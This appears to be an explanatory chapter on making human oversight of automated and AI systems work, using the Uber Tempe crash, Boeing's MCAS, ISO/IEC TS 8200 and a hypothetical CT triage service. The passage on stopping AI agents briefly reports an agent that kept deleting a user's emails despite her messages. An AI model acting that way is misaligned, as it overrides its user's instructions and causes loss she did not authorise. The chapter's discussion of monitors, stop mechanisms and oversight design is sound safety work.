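| Seconds before impact | Event |
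|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other". After each change, the system ignores her earlier positions, so it can't predict her path |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
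| 1.2 | The system finds a bicycle directly in the car's path and can no longer steer around it. It begins a one-second pause without alerting the driver |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but she got no signal that it had begun. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not just to make the impact less severe.

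The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react and stop the car. A driver watching the road would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and rarely reviewing the camera footage.

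The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and automatic braking. These switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

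Uber later changed its radar frequencies and kept Volvo's systems on. It also removed the pause and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a collision. The company reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, so it had probably overestimated the risk of letting the car act without waiting for the driver.

### What happens when nobody answers

Uber's system did have a fallback for planned handovers, such as when the car was about to leave the mapped area. It alerted the driver in advance, and if she didn't take over, it sounded a second alert and gradually slowed the car. Any request for human input needs a default action like this in case the person doesn't respond.

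Suppose radiologists in the CT service answer 80% of review requests before the deadline. If the software releases the tool's result whenever nobody answers, even perfect radiologists can stop at most 80% of wrong results. The software should therefore hold a "clear" result until someone answers, calling a second radiologist after five minutes and the clinical lead after ten. For a suspected bleed, it should alert the emergency team without waiting for an answer.

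How safe a default is depends on the state it leads to. A parked car can stay where it is, but a car that stops in a fast lane may cause another crash, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Stopping the CT tool falls somewhere between these cases. About 83 scans arrive each hour and the two reviewers can read only 20 between them, so without the tool the queue grows by about 63 scans an hour.

If 15% of the scans are emergencies, about 12 or 13 arrive each hour, and the reviewers can keep up by reading those first. The other patients wait until the hospital calls in more radiologists or sends scans elsewhere. The hospital should calculate how long these patients can safely wait and arrange for help to arrive before then. Otherwise, a clinical lead may hesitate to press "stop" because stopping also puts patients at risk.

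### The 737 MAX: an override that did not last

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots repeatedly overrode the software, but it kept acting again. The software was conventional automation that followed rules written by engineers, not AI that learned from data.

The software was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor, which wrongly showed a high angle on both flights. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

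Pilots could counter MCAS with an electric trim switch on the control wheel. But releasing the switch reset the software, according to the US aviation regulator's review, FAA (2020). If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Each activation moved it by up to 2.5 degrees from its current position. If pilots had reversed only 1.5 degrees each time, three activations would have left it 3 degrees out of position.

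The Lion Air captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that MCAS activated four times on the Ethiopian flight and that the crew eventually found it impossible to oppose. Boeing had assumed that pilots could always compensate with the control column. According to the Indonesian investigators' findings, reproduced by AirInsight, repeated activations could move the stabiliser too far for this to work.

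Boeing had also assumed that crews would respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that this figure followed FAA guidance but the Lion Air pilots took longer, and that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. The investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance and the crew's response.

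The aircraft had two cutout switches that gave the crew a lasting way to stop MCAS, by disabling the stabiliser's electric motor. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew had the same fault, used these switches and landed safely. The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew could handle the problem, and after the first crash it ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later. The earlier flight had shown that recovery was possible, but a single flight could not show how often other crews would recover.

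Boeing's redesign changed several parts of the system:

- Two sensors: MCAS no longer uses the sensors' readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- One activation: MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes too high. It resets when the angle falls again, not when pilots release the trim switch.
- The pilots' setting: when the angle returns to normal, MCAS takes account of any trim changes the pilots made instead of restoring the old position.
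- Limited movement: MCAS stops moving the stabiliser while pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.
- Independent monitoring: the flight control computers check each other and shut down wrong stabiliser commands.
- A working alert: every aircraft now warns pilots when the sensors disagree. Previously, the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

In the new design, MCAS pauses while the pilots use their trim switch and may continue afterwards, but only up to the limit of a single activation. This limits MCAS's total effect even if the pilots' override is only temporary.

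The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. Pilots received new procedures and training, but the FAA no longer counted a fast response as a safeguard.

### Keeping an override in force and passing it on

The CT service could repeat the MCAS fault with a routine database update. Suppose the radiologist changes "clear" to "bleed" at 02:14. At 02:20, late images arrive, the tool analyses the scan again and the software saves a new "clear" rating. If the report always shows the latest entry, it will show "clear" instead of her correction.

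The software should therefore check whether a human decision is in force before saving any machine output. If so, it should store the new rating next to her finding and notify her, because the late images may contain useful evidence. Closing the scan shouldn't end the override. Like releasing the trim switch, it doesn't mean she agrees to let the machine take over again.

The correction also has to reach everything that used the wrong rating. By 02:14, a nurse may have moved the patient to the waiting room, the bed system may have given away the bed, and another program may have prepared a discharge letter. Changing the rating does not reverse these actions. The hospital needs a list of every person and system that receives the tool's output, and a way to undo each resulting action. Provenance labels can help staff find these actions if the software also records which rating led to each one.

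Delaying consequences is usually easier than reversing them. A "clear" rating could at first change only the scan's place in the queue, and the hospital could hold the discharge letter until a radiologist has read the scan. The hospital could also introduce a new version of the tool in stages, using it first on 20 scans, then on 200, then on all of them. At each stage, a named person decides whether to continue.

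Reversible actions can still cause harm. The hospital can correct a discharge letter, but the patient may already have gone home. A stop can also interrupt an action halfway, so that the report records a "bleed" while the emergency screen still shows "clear". The software should complete all linked changes like these or none of them, and warn staff if it can't.

### A simpler controller that takes over

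Engineers can also automate the stop. In runtime assurance, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system while a monitor checks for danger. If the monitor detects danger, it switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have tested thoroughly.

The monitor must switch early enough for the simple controller to reach a safe state. For a car that has to stop before an obstacle, the minimum distance is

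d = v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes work and a the deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres. If the monitor switches when the obstacle is 30 metres away, even a perfect backup controller can't stop in time.

In Tempe, Volvo's automatic braking could have served as a simple backup, but the brake module had no way to give the automatic braking's commands priority. An engineer who adds a backup controller therefore has to decide which commands the machine follows when those from the backup and primary controllers conflict.

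For the CT service, the backup could be a fixed reading order, with emergencies first, then everyone else by arrival time. The monitor would switch to it if the tool stopped responding, a scan waited longer than the maximum time, or the share of "clear" ratings from one scanner suddenly rose. A person should decide when to switch back, because an automatic return could make the order change repeatedly.

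The monitor can respond only to problems it can measure. It does not detect one missed bleed among hundreds of correct results, so the service still needs radiologists to judge individual scans.

### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 asks for

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is an international technical specification, known as TS 8200, that covers how people or other systems can take control of an AI system. It describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight and gives two conditions for achieving it:

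- The system can represent its state to a controller in a way that lets the controller control it.
- The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

A controller can be an authorised person or another external agent, so both the radiologist and a simple backup program could qualify. Uber's system did not meet the first condition when it gave the driver no sign that it had detected an emergency. The logging set-up does not meet the second, because the radiologist's objection never changes the report. The original MCAS is harder to classify because neither condition specifies how long an instruction must remain effective. The aircraft responded to the pilots' trim commands, but the software soon counteracted them.

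TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and it classes any uncertain state as unsafe. The hospital should therefore assume that the release program is still running until the program confirms that it has stopped. A system is "out of control" if it is in an unsafe state and can't receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because the connection has failed. To prevent this, the CT service could install a small local program that halts releases whenever it loses contact with the central server.

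TS 8200 also distinguishes taking over control from using it. During a handover, one controller releases the switches or functions and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. Without a confirmation, a radiologist and a backup program could each leave the queue to the other. Under TS 8200, a handover should ideally take place within "reasonable" limits of time and complexity. The hospital has to use its own time budget to set the time limit in seconds.

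### Watching, deciding once or answering throughout

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify oversight arrangements by how far a person's answers can change the output. They use the oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what programs can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that sometimes pauses, asks an outside source (the oracle) a question and continues with the answer. Here, the oracle is the overseer. If T is the program and f gives the person's answer to each question, then Tᶠ is what the two compute together.

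A question is a "real query" if the answer can change which outputs are possible. The person can also reply with an emergency stop, which ends the program without an output, but having that option doesn't make a question a real query.

| Arrangement | Real queries | Example in the CT service | Formal description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The radiologist can stop the tool's report but can't change it | Total function: the program's output doesn't depend on the person |
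| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The tool presents its analysis and the radiologist decides the final result | Many-one reduction: the person's single answer is the output |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The tool asks about earlier surgery, then about a doubtful region, and uses each answer in its next step | Turing reduction: the program can keep consulting the person |

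Some involved interactions are mathematically equivalent to a single decision at the end. For example, answering 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to choosing once from 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options. A person who can answer 20 questions can't choose sensibly from a million options, so designers have to consider human limits as well as the interaction's formal type.

Each arrangement tends to fail differently. People who only watch the machine may get tired, trust it too much or lack the courage to stop it. A person who decides once at the end may have too little time or be unable to understand the output. When a person answers prompts throughout the process, roles can become unclear, and the many small answers may have little effect on the result.

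Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction between person and machine for meeting legal requirements for "effective" or "meaningful" oversight. Each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones. But this makes it harder to establish which answer or machine step caused a bad outcome. If a person decides only at the end, her contribution is clear, but she may not know how the machine reached its result. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable.

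That conclusion comes from a theoretical argument, not from measurements of real systems. A hospital could reduce the problem by recording every answer and rerunning a case with one answer changed, to see whether the outcome changes. This works best if the software behaves the same way each time and the changed answer doesn't lead to new questions. Clear responsibility can also be unfair, because, as Chiodo and colleagues warn, the person who makes the final decision can become a scapegoat for faults she couldn't prevent.

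The formal model also assumes that the oracle answers instantly. An arrangement with many real queries may therefore give the radiologist great influence in the model but still miss a 10-second deadline. The boundaries between types are debatable. The paper classifies the Tempe car as trivial monitoring because the driver couldn't change how the system made decisions, yet she could take over the steering and brakes at any time.

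### Stopping AI agents

An AI agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions, can do a lot while a person is deciding whether to stop it:

actions before the stop = actions per second × response time in seconds.

During the 12-second response from the earlier example, an agent that takes one action a second completes 12 more actions. Ten agents, each working at half that speed, complete 60. If the person is away for ten minutes, the single agent completes 600.

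A stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. When OpenClaw kept deleting Summer Yue's emails despite her messages, a separate program could have cut off its access to the mailbox. Such a program should also cancel pending commands and stop any other agents the first one has started.

The stop also has to stay in force until an authorised person lifts it. Summaries can lose instructions, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, so the software should store the stop outside the language model and keep it in force after a restart.

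If people have to approve every action, they may stop reading the requests, as Anthropic's 2026 test of dangerous commands suggests. It is better to ask only when the answer can prevent something irreversible. Claude Code's automatic mode already edits project files without asking. An email agent could similarly move messages to a recoverable folder without approval, while a separate program blocks permanent deletion until the user confirms it.

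The agent could work with a permission that expires after 10 seconds unless a monitoring program renews it. The program renews it as long as its checks find no problem. If the program fails or loses its connection, the permission expires and the agent stops. An agent that takes one action a second can complete at most ten more actions before then.

The monitor may miss the problem too, so the software should also limit the total damage. If the agent is limited to removing 20 emails an hour, it can remove at most 160 during an eight-hour night when nobody is watching. The user can restore them in the morning if the folder keeps them long enough.

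## Keeping reviewers skilled and free to disagree

An override protects patients only if a radiologist can still recognise a bleed that the tool has missed and is willing to say so. That skill and willingness can weaken over the years, even if the software never changes. Radiologists who leave most of the searching to the tool get less practice at finding bleeds, and those who get into trouble for objecting may stop doing it.

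### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of lost practice comes from industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Usually, people have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation makes both tasks harder in several ways:

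- Skill: physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored a process for a long time may now perform like a beginner. But operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running.
- Knowledge: people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute.
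- Awareness: operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks this picture.
- Attention: even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

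Bainbridge also reported a concern that operators of the first automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual control, which later generations wouldn't have. The CT service could face the same problem. A radiologist who read thousands of head scans before the tool arrived can check its output, but a trainee who has always had the tool may never learn to search a scan without it.

Her main remedy was regular practice. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely intervene.

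Bainbridge based her argument on research into process control and aviation, so a hospital can't use it to determine whether, or how quickly, radiologists lose their skills.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the patient's bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that introduced such software. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those they performed without AI in the three months after it.

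Before the introduction of AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for other factors.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall, such as the season or a change in the patients. If endoscopists tended to use the software on patients at higher risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The study also can't distinguish lost skill from less careful searching. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma, and some endoscopists may have searched less thoroughly when the software was off.

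A later Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
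|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. When adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's performance after using AI was significantly better or worse than before. The trial therefore also gives little evidence that people learn from working with the tool, although the researchers had expected the improvement to last.

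The two studies may conflict less than they seem. For experienced endoscopists in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times those before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower limit, detection would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as much as in Poland. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

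Trainees may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who had trained with AI got better results in their later work than those who had trained without it. But they studied only six people, so differences in talent could easily explain this.

A hospital therefore can't assume that its radiologists will lose skill or that they will keep it. Regular practice is a precaution that takes fairly little time. A reviewer who spends half an hour per shift reading five old scans without the tool uses about 7% of a seven-hour day and reads 1,000 scans over 200 shifts. The hospital should choose scans with a known diagnosis and show the answer immediately, since Bainbridge considered feedback essential to learning. Seeded errors in live work also provide some practice, but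 Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often just to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal, approve actions and foresee their consequences while the agent produces plans and results faster than anyone can read them. Users therefore take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, assume that code is correct if it passes automated tests, or that an agent will do what its plan says. These shortcuts give users less practice in the judgement they need.

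Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. A tired user may approve an action because the explanation sounds fluent, and that approval then counts as a success in training. Later versions might produce more explanations that are easy to approve and fewer that prompt users to check the action. The risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that this has happened.

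This is a position paper with no experiments of its own. Some of its evidence concerns people who use AI to do their own work, such as a study of brain activity in essay writers, and some consists of personal accounts by programmers. This is weak evidence that assigned overseers lose their ability to oversee. The Norwegian trial is another reason to doubt that decline is inevitable.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as a plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for research on how people think to keep up.

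Their proposals fall into six categories. Developers would build some into the software, and the organisations that use agents would adopt the rest as working practices. The table gives an example of each category for the CT service, with the evidence so far.

| Category | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The radiologist records her finding before she sees the tool's rating | Mixed: forcing people to think reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, but judging first did not help with heart sounds |
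| Decision design | Software checks routine actions, and a person approves only the consequential ones | In Anthropic's test, a classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did |
| Behavioural monitoring | The hospital checks whether reading times fall while agreement with the tool stays the same | Partly new: Mitchell and colleagues introduce two of the measures and have not tested them |
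| Training and exercises | Radiologists read scans without the tool and learn to recognise their own fatigue | Limited: AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse when the advice contained errors |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take compulsory breaks and alternate between assisted and unassisted reading | No test in the paper |
| Role design | Someone who did not choose the tool rules on objections to it | No test in the paper |

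Breaks, rotation and separate roles have the advantage of not relying on tired people to notice that they are tired. Monitoring is riskier. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start to work towards whatever it measures. If a hospital judged radiologists by how long they spend on each scan, some would leave scans open while doing something else. The clinical safety officer could use monitoring records to decide when reviewers need a break or more staff, and keep the records out of performance reviews.

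### What overseeing is like as a job

Even skilled reviewers may work badly if the task is tedious or seems pointless. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work in computer science or psychology. An AI model had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, and participants had 20 minutes to check its marks, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

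Most participants started by grading every answer themselves, out of habit, and then comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored, tired or useless. The discussions covered four qualities that could make the work better:

- Variety: rechecking straightforward answers was dull, while unusual or ambiguous ones were more engaging.
- Feedback: participants wanted to see their progress. Faas and colleagues suggest also showing them how many AI errors they had found and how their interventions had changed the grades.
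- Autonomy: participants liked to choose which answers to check. But freedom alone didn't make the work satisfying, because they were unsure what they were responsible for.
- Meaning: one participant set out to prevent students from failing because of an AI error, and had a better experience than the others in that group.

These qualities can conflict with one another and with safety. Two groups removed the button for accepting or rejecting each result because it tempted them to grade everything again. The CT service can't remove it for flagged scans, since each one needs a finding. Some participants chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which are unlikely to be the ones with the most serious errors. Radiologists could choose how to search a scan, while the service decides which scans they must read and by when.

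Feedback would be easier to provide. Each month, the hospital could show a radiologist the scans where she disagreed with the tool, along with each patient's final diagnosis. She would learn when to trust her own judgement and see which patients she had helped.

In the workshops, 12 people aged 20 to 32 did a short exercise and then described what they wanted. Faas and colleagues linked their findings to established research on job design but did not test whether the proposed interfaces help people catch more errors.

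### Turning Article 26 into working conditions

A supplier can't give the hospital's radiologists more time or authority, so Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from VDE, a German engineering association, explains that deployers must also suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise. Someone on duty therefore needs permission to switch the tool off, even at night.

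The legal scholar Melanie Fink takes a similar view of Article 14. According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), she organises its requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The hospital controls most of that environment.

It could translate the Article 26 duties into these working conditions:

1. Competence: every reviewer reads a set of head scans without the tool once a year and meets a pass mark set in advance.
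2. Training: reviewers learn where the tool tends to miss bleeds and practise overriding and stopping it. They repeat the relevant parts after each major update.
3. Authority: radiologists can override any rating, and the clinical lead on call can suspend the tool without a manager's approval.
4. Support: reviewers have enough time for each scan, a second radiologist they can ask, and a technical contact who answers at night.

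VDE expects the forthcoming European standard to cover what suppliers' instructions should say about the competence overseers need. The hospital can ask the supplier for this information now, before it signs the contract.

### Penalties and quotas

The four words in Article 26 don't expressly protect a radiologist who objects and turns out to be wrong. Whether she objects may depend on what a mistake would cost her. Let q be the probability, in her view, that the tool is wrong. If a correct objection earns her a benefit b and a mistaken one costs her c, objecting is in her own interest when

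q × b > (1 − q) × c, or q > c / (b + c).

Suppose a reviewer values the thanks for a correct objection at +1 and the reprimand for a mistaken one at −9. She would then object only if she were more than 90% sure. But if missing a bleed is 500 times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary second reading, she should object whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. So if she thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden bleed, the patient needs her to object, but she is better off staying silent.

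The formula shows how a modest penalty can push people towards silence, although few doctors calculate this way and most care about their patients. The hospital could protect reasonable objections, even those that prove wrong. For example, it could accept an objection as reasonable if the radiologist opened the images and marked a specific finding, and a second radiologist agrees that the finding deserved a closer look. Removing every consequence would go too far, because careless objections delay other patients and can replace correct results with wrong ones.

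Quotas can suppress objections even when nobody is reprimanded for objecting. Suppose a hurried reviewer takes two minutes to accept a result and eight to object. If she must close 25 cases an hour, she can object to at most one case in 15, or 6.7%. In the CT service, 7.5% of flagged results are wrong, so even a reviewer who recognised every error could not correct them all and meet her target.

Targets like this discouraged objections in Australia's Robodebt scheme. A quota for objections would be no better, since reviewers could meet it by disputing correct results. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight. To do this, a hospital could base staffing on measured review times and judge reviewers on the quality of a sample of their decisions, including those where they agreed with the tool.

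### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, people often blame the overseer, who may have had little control over what happened. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones" named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The overseer similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

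The radiologist in the logging set-up would be in this position. Her name is on the report, although nothing she pressed could have changed it. The Tempe crash is less clear-cut, because a driver who was watching the road could probably have avoided it. But Uber still shares the blame, because its system warned the driver too late to react.

The hospital can look for crumple zones before an accident by writing down, for each possible serious failure, who would have to answer for it and who could prevent it. If the radiologist would have to explain a missed bleed but only the supplier could have corrected the fault in the tool, the hospital should give her a way to act or make someone else accountable.

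### Relationships around the loop

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight is easier to understand through relationships between people than through the link between one person and a machine. She accepts that system design matters, but draws on research into professions, including radiology, which suggests that people develop expertise by working with others.

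Banks expects AI to weaken one of these relationships, the one between colleagues, because an output that looks certain gives professionals less reason to ask each other for advice. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. A radiologist who gets used to such agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to accept.

Another relationship is between professionals and developers. Developers need to see how people work, and professionals can help choose data, monitor models and explain where the tool doesn't fit. Banks also includes relationships with the people the decisions affect.

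Her article is theoretical and doesn't test whether closer relationships prevent more harm. Such relationships also can't replace a working override. In the logging set-up, a radiologist who knows the emergency doctor might phone her about the missed bleed, but a locum on her first night might not know whom to call.

Conversation can also make judgements less independent. If two radiologists discuss a scan before either has recorded a finding, the second opinion adds less evidence. The CT service could have them record their findings separately, then discuss the scans where they disagreed with each other or with the tool. Once a month, the supplier's engineers could join that discussion and hear from the radiologists which bleeds the tool keeps missing.

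## Testing whether the oversight works

Once the override works and reviewers are free to use it, the hospital still has to find out whether patients are safer. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the tool's results that reviewers reject. If p is the share of results that are wrong, s the share of wrong results that reviewers reject, and f the share of right results that they reject, then

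override rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Hospitals with very different tools and reviewers can have the same override rate. At one hospital, the tool is wrong on 2% of scans and the radiologists reject exactly those. At another, the tool is wrong on 10% of scans and the radiologists reject 2% of its results at random. Both hospitals report an override rate of 2%, but the second lets through 98% of the tool's errors. A low rate may mean a good model or an inattentive reviewer. To find out which, the hospital has to measure s and f separately, using scans with a known diagnosis.

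### Sensitivity and criterion

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying overseers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how readily they report it. In the standard model, each result gives the reviewer some evidence that it is wrong. The amount of evidence follows a bell curve, with a higher average for wrong results than for right ones. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence passes her threshold.

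The distance between the two curves is her sensitivity, d′. The threshold's distance from the midpoint between them is her criterion, c:

d′ = z(s) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(s) + z(f)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. For a reviewer who rejects 70% of wrong results and 10% of right ones, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282. Her sensitivity is 0.524 + 1.282 ≈ 1.81, and her criterion is −½ × (0.524 − 1.282) ≈ 0.38. A sensitivity of zero would mean she can't tell right results from wrong ones. Her positive criterion means she is reluctant to object.

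The table shows what happens to the day's 214 flagged scans (16 wrong results and 198 right ones) if her sensitivity stays at 1.81 and only her criterion changes.

| Criterion | Wrong results rejected | Right results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 70%, or 11 a day | 10%, or 20 a day |
| 0 | 82%, or 13 a day | 18%, or 36 a day |
| −0.38 | 90%, or 14 a day | 30%, or 59 a day |

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If rejecting a wrong result prevents harm H and rejecting a right one causes harm C, expected harm is lowest when

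c = ln[(1 − p) × C / (p × H)] / d′.

With 7.5% of flagged results wrong and a missed bleed 500 times as bad as an unnecessary second reading, the best criterion is about −2.05. The reviewer would then catch almost every error but also object to 87% of right results, so the hospital might as well give every flagged scan a second reading. Telling her to be more suspicious can't replace helping her tell right results from wrong ones. If her sensitivity were 3, she would need to object to only about 40% of right results.

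### What moves each number

Changes that give the reviewer better evidence should raise her sensitivity, such as more time per scan, the patient's history on the screen, practice with feedback, and explanations she can check against the image. Changes to the consequences of objecting should move her criterion. Reprimands for mistaken objections and extra clicks make her object less to right and wrong results alike, while a reminder that bleeds are easy to miss makes her object more to both. Some changes probably affect both sensitivity and criterion. Showing her the tool's rating first may make her reluctant to object and shorten her search.

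*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why a test should report both numbers, although its overseers were language models rather than people. Five models checked restaurant recommendations for 19 requests. For each request, one version was correct and another broke one of the user's requirements. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same, but varied the account of how an AI assistant had supposedly checked its work and whether each customer review was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described.

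A detailed account made the overseers more inclined to reject recommendations rather than more gullible. They caught over 99% of the errors without an account and all of them with the most detailed one, but they also rejected more correct recommendations. The most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling the reviews greatly reduced these false alarms but didn't eliminate them.

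The two Anthropic models barely changed, so the effect isn't universal. Errors were easy to catch because the evidence against every wrong recommendation was on the screen, so the results don't show how the overseers would handle hidden errors. A tester who counted only caught errors would have concluded that the accounts did no harm.

People may respond differently from language models. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that such warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. A hospital that tries a warning should measure both s and f, because radiologists could object more often without getting better at finding bleeds.

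### How many seeded errors to use

To seed an error in the CT service, a tester takes an archived scan with a confirmed bleed, gives it a "clear" rating and adds it to the review queue. Suppose the hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 90% of such errors. If their true detection rate were 90% and each catch were independent, they would catch all n seeded errors with probability 0.9ⁿ. At any lower rate, a perfect score would be even less likely. The hospital therefore needs

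0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4.

To show with 95% confidence that reviewers detect at least 90% of errors, a hospital can seed 29 errors, and reviewers must catch all of them. If the hospital allows one miss, it needs 46 seeded errors, and if it allows two, it needs 61. To show at least 95% detection with the same confidence, reviewers must catch all of 59 seeded errors.

A short test like this fails many good reviewers. A team that catches 95% of errors would score 29 out of 29 only 23% of the time. The target may also be unrealistic, since the original radiology reports in the 2020 study of 18 hospitals missed 10.9% of bleeds. A longer test with a lower target is more informative. Catching 87 of 100 seeded errors shows at least 80% detection with 95% confidence, and a team that catches 89% would pass about four times in five.

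The test has to include correct results too, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. The hospital should also check why the radiologist objected. Chen and colleagues counted a "right-reason hit" when the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation violated. A radiologist should likewise have to mark the bleed, since an objection based on a harmless calcium deposit would be right only by luck.

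If all 29 seeded errors are large bleeds, the hospital will learn little about whether reviewers catch thin ones, so it should set a separate target for each kind of bleed the tool often misses. A team's total can also hide a weak reviewer. Testing ten radiologists individually would take 290 seeded errors, which the hospital could spread over separate practice sessions.

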